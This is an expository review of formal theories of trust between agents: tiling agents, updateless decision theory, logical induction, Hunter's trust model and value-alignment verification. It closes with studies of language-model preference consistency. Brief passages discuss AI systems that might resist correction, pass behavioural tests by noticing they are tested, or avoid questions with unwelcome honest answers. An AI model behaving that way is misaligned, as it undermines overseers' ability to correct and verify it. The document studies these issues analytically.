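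Demski suspects no simple theory of legitimacy exists, and hopes people and AI systems could start from a rough idea of it and improve it together. A commenter objected that people's ideas of legitimacy conflict just as their values do, so slightly different starting points could lead to results that each side would reject.

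## Trust as having no wish to change the other agent

In the models so far, A either lets B decide or takes over the decision. But A might also be able to change B, for example by retraining an employee, editing a program, or rewriting A's own code before it next runs. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines trust in terms of this ability. A trusts B if, given the opportunity, A would not prefer to modify B.

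Such a claim makes sense only relative to a stated set of modifications. The earlier Betty mistakes one yogurt in ten for candy, and if Alice leaves her alone, the average cost is 0.57.

| The only change Alice could make | Average cost after the change | Does Alice trust Betty as she is? |
|---|---|---|
| Betty always uses a spoon | 1 | yes |
| Betty always uses her fingers | 3 | yes |
| Betty sniffs the bowl first and is never wrong | 0.3 | no |

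If B tries to maximise A's payoffs, A totally trusts B exactly when there is no possible decision in which A would want to overwrite B's choice with a fixed option. Overwriting of this sort is the kind of change in the first two rows, so total trust extends the trust described there to every decision.

### Four uses of the definition

Demski and colleagues have four applications in mind, which differ in who trusts whom:

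- **AI to AI.** An AI system with a safeguard should not want to remove the safeguard from its later self.
- **Agent to agent.** A theory of rational choice that advises its followers to adopt a different theory is in a sense inconsistent. Causal decision theory, which ranks actions by what they would bring about, fails this way in Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor puts a large sum in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave a smaller sum behind. An agent that follows the causal theory takes both, because leaving the smaller sum can't fill the box, but beforehand it would want to become an agent that leaves the smaller sum.
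- **Human to AI.** If people built AI systems to a given design, would they have reason to wish the design were different?
- **AI to human.** When people come to correct an AI system or shut it down, it should have no wish to interfere, either by preventing them or by encouraging them. Researchers call this corrigibility.

The last use shows that whether an AI counts as trusting its user depends heavily on which modifications are in the set. Good advice changes a person too, so if the set includes giving information, any AI that wants to tell its user something useful counts as not trusting the user. The set has to include manipulation but leave out explanation, which again raises Demski's problem of saying which changes are legitimate.

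For the first use, Demski and colleagues treat an agent over time as a series of agent-moments, each making a single decision. A set of properties tiles if earlier moments trust later ones with respect to modifications that could violate those properties. The name comes from how tiles repeat across a floor. A desirable property rarely tiles alone. For example, a program that never deletes backups may drop that rule to save time if it doesn't care whether its later self deletes them. A proof of tiling therefore usually has to cover the design of the whole agent.

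### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

The first tiling agents, described in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), take an action only if they can prove it is safe. A parent agent that is considering building a child with the same rule can read the child's code and prove that the child will act only if it finds a proof that the action is safe. To conclude that the child's actions will be safe, the parent also needs the principle that whatever the child can prove is true.

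To trust a child that uses the same axioms and rules of proof, the parent must trust its own proofs in general. Löb's theorem rules this out, because a consistent system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove "if P is provable in this system, then P is true" only when it can already prove P. The parent would therefore have to prove each of the child's actions safe one by one, which defeats the purpose of building a child that can work things out for itself. If the parent's system included the general principle that whatever it proves is true, it could prove every statement, including that every action is safe.

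The parent can trust a child that uses weaker axioms, but that child can trust only a still weaker one, and the chain has to end. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found constructions that avoid this weakening, but none that would suit a real agent. In one of them, an agent that starts from ordinary arithmetic comes to believe that standard set theory contains a contradiction.

Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the obstacle doesn't carry over to agents that reason with probabilities. The proof of Löb's theorem requires that a system can prove it has proved something. A probabilistic reasoner knows its own probabilities only to within a margin that can be as small as we like but never zero. This margin blocks the proof.

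A probabilistic version of Löb's theorem fails when F is a contradiction. A suitable probabilistic reasoner knows that the probabilities of F and its negation add up to 1, so it knows that it gives F a very low probability. It can therefore prove "if I am at least 90 per cent sure of F, then F is true", because the first half is false. The theorem would then require it to prove F, but it can disprove F. This argument doesn't work for an ordinary logical system, because such a system can't prove that it will never prove a contradiction.

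Armstrong removed an obstacle but did not prove that any agent tiles. In *Seeking Collaborators* (2024), Demski writes that he lost interest in the Löb's theorem approach partly because he thinks expected value better describes what agents do. An agent that compares expected values only has to expect that its later self will do at least as well unmodified as modified, and doesn't need a proof that each action is safe.

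### Updateless decision theory

An agent that maximises expected value can still distrust its later self, as in counterfactual mugging, a problem devised by Vladimir Nesov. Omega, a perfect predictor, flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If tails, Omega gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. The agent knows all this in advance.

Before the flip, being an agent that pays has an expected value of ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45, and being one that refuses has an expected value of $0. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses $10. An agent that follows causal decision theory would refuse at that point. So would one that follows evidential decision theory, which ranks actions by how good an outcome the agent would expect on learning that it had taken them. Either agent would therefore want to modify itself before the flip so that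 it could not refuse later.

Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT), from 2009, removes the reason for rewiring. The agent chooses the response it would have wanted to commit to before it observed anything, judging by its original probabilities. In the mugging it pays the $10, as its earlier self would have wanted.

A policy assigns an action to every observation the agent might make, and memories count as part of the observation. Dai's first version, UDT 1.0, chooses one action at a time. Given an observation o, it picks the action a with the highest value of

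E(u | the response to o is a),

where u is utility and E is the average under the agent's original probabilities.

UDT 1.0 can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent presses a red or a green button, forgets its choice, and then presses again, knowing this is the second time. It gets $10 for green twice, $5 for red twice, and nothing for one of each. If it thinks it picks green the other time with probability g, the expected value is 10g dollars for green and 5(1 − g) dollars for red. It presses red whenever g is below one third, so it may end up with $5 instead of $10. In 2010 Dai corrected this with UDT 1.1, which compares whole policies and so picks green both times.

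### A short proof and what it leaves out

Demski and colleagues' first theorem concerns UDT 1.1. Some of the agent's actions are self-modifying, meaning they force it to respond in a particular way to certain observations. Every such action has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but modifies nothing. For example, a robot might only pretend to solder its own circuits.

We can then rewrite any policy that contains self-modifying actions. We replace each of these actions with its lookalike, write the forced responses directly into the policy, and repeat until no self-modification is left. The result is the effective policy, which behaves outwardly like the original. Demski and colleagues assume that this process always ends in a single result.

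They also assume policy fairness, meaning that two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. An agent may lose utility for walking east, because it could have walked another way, but not for running on a particular kind of processor.

**Theorem 1.** Under policy fairness, UDT 1.1 does not strictly prefer any self-modifying policy.

The proof is that every self-modifying policy has an effective policy that modifies nothing and is equally good, so no self-modifying policy can be better than all the others. In the mugging, rewiring oneself to pay and simply paying are both worth $45.

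Fairness excludes a common reason to edit a program, which is to get the same answers faster or with less electricity. The theorem also allows the agent to modify itself to switch between two policies that have different effects but are equally good.

Demski and colleagues find the result unsatisfying for a different reason. UDT 1.1 chooses all its responses in a single calculation, so no earlier decision-maker has to trust a later one. A powerful agent also couldn't realistically be built this way, because it would have to work out in advance what to do in every situation it might face.

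### Trust without prediction

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had already proposed the Vingean principle as a requirement for such a result. Under this principle, a theorem about trust must allow for a truster that can't predict what the trustee will do, and trust has to come from more abstract knowledge of how the trustee decides. Someone who could predict every move of a stronger chess player could play just as well themselves, and wouldn't need the stronger player.

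Reflective oracles, an earlier tool for probabilistic agents, fail this requirement. They let agents form consistent beliefs about agents like themselves, but only by letting them foresee the output of any computation, including their own. Demski notes in *Seeking Collaborators* that it is easy to trust someone when you can anticipate everything they will do.

UDT 1.0 is more promising because it considers each response without settling the others. But in cases like the two buttons, an agent stuck on red would have good reason to turn itself into a UDT 1.1 agent. Demski and colleagues first rule these cases out with an assumption called policy coordination. If some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual one, then at every observation the agent must judge that policy's action at least as good as its own. The two buttons violate this because pressing green twice is the better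 policy, but an agent that puts g at 0.2 values green at 2 and red at 4.

**Theorem 2.** If policy fairness and policy coordination both hold, a UDT 1.0 agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

Suppose the agent did strictly prefer a self-modifying action. Fairness implies that the effective policy is as good overall as the agent's actual policy. Coordination then implies that the agent must judge the lookalike action at least as good as the self-modifying one, which contradicts the strict preference.

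The authors call their own assumption bold and unjustifiable. It amounts to the agent believing that its decisions are good, so the theorem explains little about why an agent should trust itself.

### Theorem 3

Their third theorem derives trust from what the agent knows about its own way of deciding. It has five assumptions:

- **Limited self-modification.** Each self-modifying action forces the response to exactly one other observation, and the forced response is not itself a self-modification.
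- **Fine-grained fairness.** A self-modifying action is worth exactly as much as its lookalike would be if the agent were going to give the forced response anyway.
- **Knowledge of the decision procedure.** The agent is certain that its responses will be whatever UDT 1.0 selects, though it need not know which responses those are.
- **Action coordination.** The agent is certain that the best response to the other observation, considered alone, is also the one that belongs to the best pair of actions.
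- **Faith in joint argmax.** "Argmax" means the option with the highest value. If the agent leaves the second response open, as "whichever response belongs to the best pair", it expects at least as much utility as it would from the best pair spelled out action by action.

**Theorem 3.** Under these assumptions, UDT 1.0 does not strictly prefer any self-modifying action.

The proof is a chain of comparisons. "Now" refers to the observation at which the agent could modify itself, and "later" refers to the observation whose response it would force, although the formal model does not explicitly include time.

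| What the agent evaluates | Compared with the row above | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| modifying itself now | | |
| the lookalike now, the forced response later | equal | fine-grained fairness |
| the best ordinary action now, the forced response later | at least as good | the lookalike is one of the ordinary actions |
| the best ordinary action now, the best specific response later | at least as good | the forced response is one of the possible responses |
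| the best ordinary action now, "whichever response belongs to the best pair" later | at least as good | faith in joint argmax |
| the best ordinary action now, "whichever response is best alone" later | equal | action coordination |
| the best ordinary action now | equal | knowledge of the decision procedure |

The last row is therefore at least as good as the first, and the agent has no reason to modify itself. This satisfies the Vingean principle because the agent never has to know what it will do later.

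Trust depends mostly on faith in joint argmax, as a small example shows. In the morning, a delivery program can either hard-code its evening route or leave the choice until evening. It values the northern route at 6 and the southern route at 4. It knows that its evening self will pick the route with the higher value, but it hasn't worked out from its own values which route that is, so it considers the two equally likely. Leaving the choice open then seems to be worth 5, so the program prefers to hard-code the northern route. It therefore distrusts its evening self, even though that self would have taken the northern route anyway.

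To avoid this, the program has to value the open choice at 6 or more without knowing which route will be chosen. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. They concede that the assumption almost violates the Vingean principle, since the agent's estimates have to be as good as if it knew its future actions.

The assumption sets only a lower limit on the value a program gives the open choice, so it doesn't rule out overestimates. A program that values the open choice at 9 also satisfies the assumption and doesn't modify itself, though it will get only 6. An overconfident agent can therefore tile as well as an accurate one. The theorem shows that the agent trusts its later self, but not that this trust is justified.

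The authors name other weaknesses too. The agent has to form expectations about its own expectations, and the known framework for doing this without contradiction requires more computation than any real machine could perform. They think the strict limit on self-modification could be relaxed, but not entirely. An agent that learns from experience can't find out how good a permanent change is, because it never sees all the consequences.

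### Reasoners that haven't finished thinking

The delivery program has all the facts it needs but hasn't finished its calculation. Standard probability theory can't represent this kind of uncertainty, because it gives probability 1 to everything that follows logically from a certainty. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that can represent it. The algorithm gives a probability to every statement in a formal language, including statements about long computations and about its own probabilities, and refines these probabilities over time.

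The algorithm treats probabilities as prices in a market where simple programs trade. It sets the prices so that no trader that runs in a reasonable time can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. Such a reasoner, called a logical inductor, makes mistakes, but no such trader can exploit them forever.

Logical inductors also come to trust themselves in a limited sense. In the long run, if an inductor supposes only that its later probability for a claim will be above some threshold, its present probability for the claim is at least roughly that threshold. This property has the same form as the inequality that defines total trust.

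UDT is hard to combine with logical induction. An updateless agent acts on its earliest probabilities, and a logical inductor's earliest probabilities can be almost anything, because it has done so little computation by then. Demski and colleagues want the agent to act as if it had learned from later reasoning whenever that does no harm. Their example is a counterfactual mugging in which Omega's coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and the agent first watches some practice flips.

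In one version, Omega considers only what the agent would do after the flips it actually saw. The agent should pay if the chance of heads is below 10/11. After ten practice flips that all land heads, its estimate is 11/12, so it should refuse. In the other version, Omega considers what the agent would have done after every possible series of practice flips. The agent should pay whatever it saw, as with a fair coin. UDT 1.1 makes the right choice in both versions because it ignores evidence only when doing so increases its expected winnings. How to build an inductor that treats its own calculations this way is an open problem.

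Ed, a doctoral student in mathematics, addresses the weak point of Theorem 3 in *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, research notes written after September 2025. If the agent undervalues its later choice by at most ε, the strength of its preference for modifying itself is also at most ε. The delivery program reaches this limit exactly, since it undervalues the open choice by 1 and prefers hard-coding by 1.

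Ed then lets the agent face the same pair of decisions repeatedly and learn from the results, and shows that the average error shrinks to zero. The proof needs extra assumptions. One is that the agent's response to one observation gives no information about its response to the other. Ed can drop this assumption if the agent commits to trying every combination of ordinary actions infinitely often, though ever more rarely. The result doesn't help with a decision that the agent makes only once. Because it guarantees only that the average error shrinks, the agent may still want to modify itself in some early rounds, when it has learned the least.

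### When one reasoner should trust another

Demski has since given the updateless questions lower priority. In the project Demski now describes to prospective research fellows, one logical inductor represents human scientific and philosophical progress, another represents progress in AI, and the question is when the first should trust the second. This setup is closer to how people come to rely on AI systems, since both sides are still reasoning and they start from different beliefs.

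In *What comes with cheap math* (2026), Demski reports on two months of this work with Anson Berns. They are adapting to logical inductors the results on total trust and those of Herrmann and colleagues on delegation to agents with other values. This gives them an abstract criterion of trustworthiness, which they apply to specific proposals. Berns has worked mostly on negative results and Demski on positive ones.

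Most of the mathematics comes from Claude Opus 4.8, an AI model made by Anthropic, which also writes versions of it in the proof-checking language Lean. Demski had not yet read the Lean versions when he wrote the post, but he had already caught several large gaps between Claude's claims and what Lean had verified. He adds that Lean can check an argument but can't assess whether a model of the world is a good one.

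He also lists shortcomings of the current model. It leaves out self-fulfilling predictions, such as when a forecast that a bank will fail causes a run on it. It covers only what an AI system should aim at, not whether training would produce a system with that aim. Its agents take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so they would fail the tiling condition that Demski began with.

### Comparison with preference orders

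Unlike Hunter's test, the no-modification definition doesn't require A to know B's ranking of states, to know which states B can tell apart, or to predict B's top action. A can trust B if it expects B to do at least as well as any modified version of B. In the umbrella example, A can trust a well-informed B with the same preferences, because forcing B always to take the umbrella, or always to leave it, would make things worse.

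However, A needs numerical utilities and probabilities, including probabilities for what B's way of deciding will lead to. The theorems also require the earlier and later self to share one utility function and one set of probabilities, so they are about an agent that trusts a copy of itself. In Hunter's terms, A and B have the same preferences from the start, so the hard question of what B wants does not arise. Assuming coherent preferences also idealises current AI systems because, as Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge, neural networks may have preferences that are not transitive or that change with context.

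Tiling preserves an agent's goals, whether good or bad. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026), which studies agents that verify a modification before accepting it, describes how the true score can fall when an agent improves itself as measured by a proxy, even though its goals never change. Such an agent might have no wish to change its later self even when people have good reason to change it.

The definition also counts some cases as trust that few people would. Suppose Betty is never wrong about the snack but enjoys making a mess, which gives Alice an average loss of 3. Alice could teach her always to use a spoon, which would reduce the loss to 1, but the effort of teaching her would add a loss of 4. Alice prefers to leave Betty as she is, so by this definition she trusts her, even though she knows Betty will make a mess whenever there is yogurt. If Alice can feed herself, she still shouldn't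 let Betty choose.

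## When a machine's decisions can be trusted

Hunter ends the paper on trust over action with a use for the model that the paper itself labels speculative. The question is whether we can trust an intelligent machine to make ethical decisions. The argument has four steps:

1. Utilitarian ethics judges an action by how much good it does overall, for everyone.
2. A value function, which gives each state a number for how good it is, can therefore represent the whole ethical theory.
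3. We can write down which states a machine thinks possible and how it ranks all states.
4. The trust model compares rankings, so we can use it to work out when to rely on the machine's ethical decisions.

The fourth step of Hunter's argument works only if the truster ranks states by overall good rather than personal preference. Hunter concludes that we can trust a machine to behave ethically when we can trust its decisions to be consistent with our own preferences over states. But those preferences may be selfish. By this standard, a burglar could trust a lock-picking robot to behave ethically.

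### The overdue brakes

In Hunter's example, a different Alice has to get to an important meeting, and missing it or even arriving late would have dire consequences. Her assistant, Bob, knows that the brakes on her car are due for replacement but will probably hold. Her driver, Craig, doesn't know about the brakes. Should Bob tell them?

Hunter gives no numbers, so we have to invent some. Suppose that if Bob speaks up, Alice waits for another car and misses the meeting, a loss of 100. Being late is also a loss of 100, and a fatal crash is a loss of 1,000,000.

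| | Brakes hold (0.99) | Brakes fail, Alice is late (0.009) | Brakes fail, fatal crash (0.001) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob speaks up | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Bob keeps quiet | 0 | 100 | 1,000,000 | 1,000.9 |

Bob should speak up, as Hunter says, but Hunter's reason is too strong. He argues that people usually value a human life above any amount of profit, so any chance of a fatal crash is reason enough to speak up. If the chance of a crash were 1 in 20,000, the average loss from keeping quiet would be about 51, and Bob should keep quiet. Avoiding that conclusion would require a life to outweigh every other benefit at any odds, but then Alice should never get into a car, since even sound brakes can fail.

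Even the repaired trust model has trouble with this example. Keeping quiet is best if the brakes will hold, and speaking up is best if they will cause a crash. Nobody can tell these states apart in advance, so they belong in the same cell, but no action is best in both. Every possible Bob therefore fails the test, including one who does what the table recommends.

We can avoid this problem by including the risk in the states. The list of facts would include "Alice is riding with overdue brakes" but not how the journey ends, and the truster would rank that state below "Alice misses the meeting". Bob knows whether the brakes are overdue, so he passes if he ranks the two states the same way. But somebody has to do the arithmetic in the table first, because the ranking only records its result. Hunter acknowledges that a utilitarian analysis needs a value for each outcome and a probability for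 each kind of brake failure.

### Replacing people with machines

Hunter calls an ethical problem replaceable with respect to an agent if the ranking of the actions stays the same whether that agent is a human or a machine.

Suppose Alice and Craig are machines with backups. A crash would destroy expensive hardware and a little data, a loss of perhaps 10,000. The average loss from keeping quiet is now 10.9, while the loss from speaking up is still 100. This reverses the ranking of the two choices, so the problem is not replaceable.

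This depends on the numbers and on who else is in the car. If a taxi were waiting outside, speaking up might cost only 5. Bob should then speak up whether the passengers were people or machines, and the problem would be replaceable. With the original numbers, if only one of Alice and Craig is a machine, a crash costs about 505,000 and Bob should still speak up. The ranking reverses only when both are machines. Hunter defines replaceability for one agent at a time but swaps both passengers in the example.

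More importantly, neither passenger makes the decision. Hunter set out to ask whether a machine would choose as a human decision-maker would, and the decision-maker here is Bob. He isn't in the car, so replacing him with a machine leaves every number in the table unchanged, and the problem is replaceable with respect to him. This doesn't establish whether a machine in Bob's job would use those numbers. If it did, it would rightly treat human and machine passengers differently.

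Hunter also discusses an argument by Grau that utilitarian reasoning is appropriate only for agents with a sense of self. Without one, calculation can produce results that conflict with our intuitions. But a machine with a sense of self may want to preserve itself, which is another problem. Hunter concludes that machines can replace humans in these problems only if we value their existence equally. In the brakes example, though, a tenth of the value would be enough, because Bob should speak up whenever a crash costs more than 99,100.

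### Where the values come from

Hunter concedes that it is hard to know where a machine's utility function would come from. The paper mentions two proposals: teaching machines to behave morally and having them acquire values through machine learning. It describes the second as promising but difficult to implement.

People may not be able to tell whether an AI agent matches their preferences. In an experiment in *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), participants made choices and also wrote instructions for an AI agent, then picked one of two agents to decide for them. They mostly picked the one they thought was better, but they were often wrong, and the share who picked the agent that matched them better was not significantly above 50 per cent. Specialists make mistakes too. *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences* (2024) cites work that found major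 flaws in the reward functions people had designed for self-driving cars.

Some ethical theories don't rank states. In *Trust and Cooperation*, Kuipers lists virtues, duties and contractual agreements as the main alternatives to maximising utility, and notes that philosophers haven't reached a consensus. Hunter accepts that such a theory would require significant changes to the model.

Some theories need less change than this suggests. The state-by-state test uses only the truster's set of acceptable actions in each state, which a theory that just labels actions as permitted or forbidden can supply. If Bob has a duty to warn people of danger, the only acceptable action is to speak up, and a machine passes if that is always its top choice.

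Duties that apply to each person separately are harder to represent by ranking states. Suppose Alice and Bob both believe that they must not lie, even to prevent two lies by other people. Alice ranks the states in which she has lied lowest, and Bob ranks those in which he has lied lowest. A comparison of their rankings would count this as a disagreement, although they have the same ethics. Virtue ethics is also difficult to represent because it is partly about what sort of person to be. If Bob warns Alice only to get Craig into trouble, he still passes the test because he makes the right choice.

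### Facts that nobody listed

Even a utilitarian machine with the right values can go wrong if its model of the world leaves out something important, because the action with the highest utility in the model may be a bad one. Kuipers argues that every agent has to reason with simplified models, because the world is too complicated to represent in full. The omissions are often harmless, as when astronomers treat the Earth as a single point to calculate orbits.

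Kuipers gives the example of the Moral Machine, a large online survey about a runaway car that has to kill one group of people or another. He objects that its narrow framing forces a choice between two terrible outcomes when a wider one would allow a better solution. His main concern, though, is models that leave out trust. An agent that maximises a measure that omits trust will exploit anyone who makes themselves vulnerable to it, and people will then be less willing to cooperate.

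The brakes example leaves out trust in this way. Suppose the passengers are machines, so that keeping quiet carries an average penalty of 10.9. If there is an even chance that Alice finds out later, and her loss of trust in Bob adds a penalty of 200, the average rises to 110.9, and Bob should now speak up. The trust test can't detect an omission like this because it compares two rankings of the same states, so the machine passes if it and the truster both overlook the same thing.

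### A driver's test for values

The third step of the argument assumes that we can write down the machine's ranking. If the machine learned its behaviour, somebody first has to find out what the ranking is. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) proposed a short set of questions, like a driver's test, to check whether a robot's values agree with a person's.

Their robot follows a policy over many steps, and its actions can have chance results. A reward function R gives each state a number, and a policy is optimal if it has the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less. Let R be the person's reward function, R′ the robot's, and OPT( ) the set of optimal policies. The robot is exactly aligned if

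OPT(R′) ⊆ OPT(R).

This means that every policy the robot might consider best is also best for the person. The condition has the same form as the repaired test of support, but it compares whole policies by expected value instead of single actions by rank.

To turn this into a test, Brown and colleagues assume that both reward functions are weighted sums of the same features. In the brakes example, the features could be fatal crashes and missed meetings. Speaking up leads to no crashes and one missed meeting. Keeping quiet leads on average to 0.001 crashes and 0.009 missed meetings. If a machine counts a crash as a loss of c and a missed meeting as a loss of m, it will speak up when

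m < 0.001c + 0.009m,

which means when c is more than 991 times m. In the first table c is 10,000 times m. A machine that puts it at 2,000 times has different values but still makes the right choice, so it should pass. Larger problems give one inequality for each pair of a best action and a worse one. Many of these are redundant, and the test consists of the rest.

The inequalities have to be strict to rule out the indifferent trustee. A robot whose weights are all zero is indifferent, so every policy is optimal for it, including the person's favourite.

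Brown and colleagues prove that exact verification is possible if the tester can ask the robot for its weights, its rewards for particular states, the long-run values it gives to states and actions, or its preferences between courses of events. With k features, the tester needs at most k sample rewards. In one small grid world with a goal square and dangerous water, two questions about preferences were enough. They also show that if a tester can build test environments and see the robot's entire policy in each, two such environments are enough to check approximate alignment across every environment with the same states and rewards.

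Watching the robot isn't enough for exact verification, because however often it has acted well in a state, it might act badly there the next time. Testing can also be difficult if the tester can't write down their own values. In a driving simulator, Brown and colleagues estimated these values from answers about which of two drives was better. With a simulated person answering, the best tests classified every robot correctly, and one of them needed only six questions. In a pilot study with real people's answers, accuracy was 72 per cent.

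The proof assumes that the robot is rational, in the sense that it always maximises its own reward function, and that it shares the person's features. Brown and colleagues consider the second assumption the biggest, but say that the features can be as complicated as necessary and that robots can learn to notice when one is missing. The method also depends on truthful answers, because a machine that gives the expected answers will pass whatever its values are. Santos-Grueiro (2026) argues in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* that passing a finite behavioural test doesn't uniquely identify a system's underlying alignment if the system can respond to signs that it is being tested.

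Randomness makes testing harder still. In *Trustworthiness in Stochastic Systems*, Chien and Danks (2025) define trust as making oneself vulnerable because one justifiably expects the other party to support one's values. They point out that a system might do something unusual only once in 10,000 outputs. A tester who checked 10,000 outputs would still have a 37 per cent chance of missing it, and would need to check about 30,000 to bring that chance below 5 per cent. They don't recommend removing all randomness, because much of it is harmless. For example, someone who asks for a picture of a grilled cheese sandwich may not care which way the bread is cut.

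People who use an AI assistant also depend on the company that makes it. Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, argue that trust is justified only if both the assistant and its developer are competent and aligned. If the car's manufacturer supplied Alice's assistant, the manufacturer might have its own reasons for not wanting the brakes mentioned. Manzini and colleagues therefore want evidence about the assistant's design, the company's practices and outside oversight.

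### Autonomous and creative machines

There is also a more general argument that some machines are untrustworthy by nature. A theorem from logic-based AI concerns an agent A that has a goal, tells B about it, and asks B to contribute an action. B agrees. The theorem is that if B is both autonomous and creative, an ideal observer will find B untrustworthy with respect to that action and goal. The terms have special meanings:

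- B is creative if it does things that surprise others, given what they believe and expect.
- B is autonomous if it acts only when doing so is best for itself, and no computation can settle in general whether it is.
- The ideal observer knows what every agent believes and wants, and reasons perfectly, but can't solve problems that are impossible for any computer.

In the proof, B may want to surprise A by not doing what A expects, because B is creative. Because B is also autonomous, the observer can't work out whether it will. The proof also uses the principle that the observer finds B untrustworthy if the observer considers B equally likely to meet or not meet the conditions for trust and has no other reason to trust B.

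The argument depends on that principle, but the proof doesn't establish that it applies. Not being able to work something out in general doesn't make both answers equally likely. No program can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop, but we can easily see that many particular programs will. Similarly, an observer might have excellent evidence about this B, such as a long record of keeping its agreements.

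The computer simulations that accompany the theorem support this reading. In a world of toy blocks, one agent asks another to remove a block that is in the way. When the observer can prove that the second agent will do it, the observer trusts that agent. In the next simulation, the only important change is that the observer no longer knows whether the second agent believes the action is necessary, so the proof fails. Because the observer distrusts any agent whose cooperation it can't prove, it no longer trusts the second agent, even though no agent has become more creative.

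An agent can also be unpredictable and still deserve trust, like the strong chess player in the work on tiling. If Bob surprises Alice by having the brakes replaced overnight, she gets to the meeting safely.

### Do language models have a preference order?

Hunter's model applies to an AI system only if the system ranks states the same way from one decision to the next. The best evidence that language models do something like this comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked which the model preferred. They looked for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle.

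To get these results, Mazeika and colleagues presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers. Combining answers can hide inconsistent choices, as *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows. The study asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, using six sets of violations of differing severity, each in two presentation orders, which gave 60 sets of choices. In 36 of these, a single ranking matched the model's more likely answer for every pair. The model gave each of those answers at least 90 per cent of the time in only eight of the 36.

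Swapping which violation came first changed the ranking, or the way the answers failed to form one, in 26 of 30 cases. GPT-5.2 was the most consistent model, but its ranking still changed in half of its cases. After averaging, four of the five models appeared to have a stable moral ranking, and these rankings were nearly identical. For three of those four models, the average ranking matched none of the rankings in the separate sets. The models had to answer without reasoning first, which may have made them less consistent.

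The inconsistency may have a structure. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on every pair from lists of 50 items. In one task, which used characters from the Moral Machine, gpt-oss-20b would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete. Inconsistencies remained even when the wording and order were fixed. A mixture of several rankings often predicted the choices better than one noisy ranking. On the Moral Machine task, the effective number of rankings ranged from one for Gemma 4 31B to nearly five for DeepSeek-R1 14B.

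In Hunter's model, a trustee with several rankings is like one whose preferences the truster doesn't know, so it has to pass the test for trust under each ranking. Wasson and colleagues found less support for mixtures than Chawla and colleagues did, but they used a different test. They checked whether any mixture could account for the choice probabilities, and one could for only 13 of their 60 sets. Chawla and colleagues measured how well a mixture predicted new choices, and allowed for some random answers.

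A model's preferences can also depend on the task it is doing. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, collected over 1.2 million choices from five models, either with no context or while the model was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order of 50 outcomes stayed much the same, but the rates at which models traded one outcome for another, such as lives in one region for lives in another, changed by a median factor of 2.47.

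A shift of that size could change what Bob does. A machine that counts a crash as 2,000 times as bad as a missed meeting warns about the brakes. If the ratio falls by a factor of 2.47, to about 810, the machine gives no warning. A machine that starts at 10,000 would still warn after the same fall. So a tester who can't control the context should require a wide margin.

### From stated preferences to behaviour

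The studies above asked models to make hypothetical choices. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then start work on the one they chose. More capable models had stronger preferences and fewer cycles, which supports the trend Mazeika and colleagues found. But all 20 tended to avoid questions that asked for an ethical judgement, and questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. The second tendency is worrying for anyone who wants a machine in Bob's job, although avoiding a question isn't the same as concealing the answer when somebody asks.

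A preference may also have no effect on how well a model works. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) attached outcomes to tasks to test whether models perform better for outcomes they prefer. The models solved 57.7 per cent of a set of programming problems with a preferred outcome, 59.5 per cent with a less preferred one, and 57.3 per cent with no incentive.

The first step of Hunter's argument requires knowing whether a model is utilitarian, which is also hard to tell. An earlier study reported that OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini gave more utilitarian answers than GPT-4o to the trolley problem, which asks whether to sacrifice one person to save several. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) repeats the experiment with four models and several wordings. When the question was reworded to avoid triggering a memorised answer and to remove misleading framing, GPT-4o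 gave utilitarian answers at least 99 per cent of the time, like the reasoning models.

When language models work together, one of them may be the truster, and its trust is no easier to measure. In *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models*, Buyl, Fettach and colleagues tested three older models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3, each paired with a copy of itself. They tried to build trust through a short friendly chat, a scripted conversation, or instructions that described an existing relationship. They then measured trust with a psychological questionnaire, with games in which the truster could invest imaginary money with its partner, and by whether the partner could change the truster's mind on a disputed question.

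The measures of trust disagreed, as methods that raised a model's stated trust in its partner tended to lower its investments when the budget was $1,000, with a correlation of −0.54. The partner's arguments were identical in every condition, but the models were much easier to persuade after an attempt to build trust. With one combination of chat and instructions, the persuasion rate on a set of contentious questions rose by 25 percentage points on average. In a formal model with trust partitions, A should believe more of what B reports only after learning something about what B can tell apart, and a few rounds of small talk don't provide that information.
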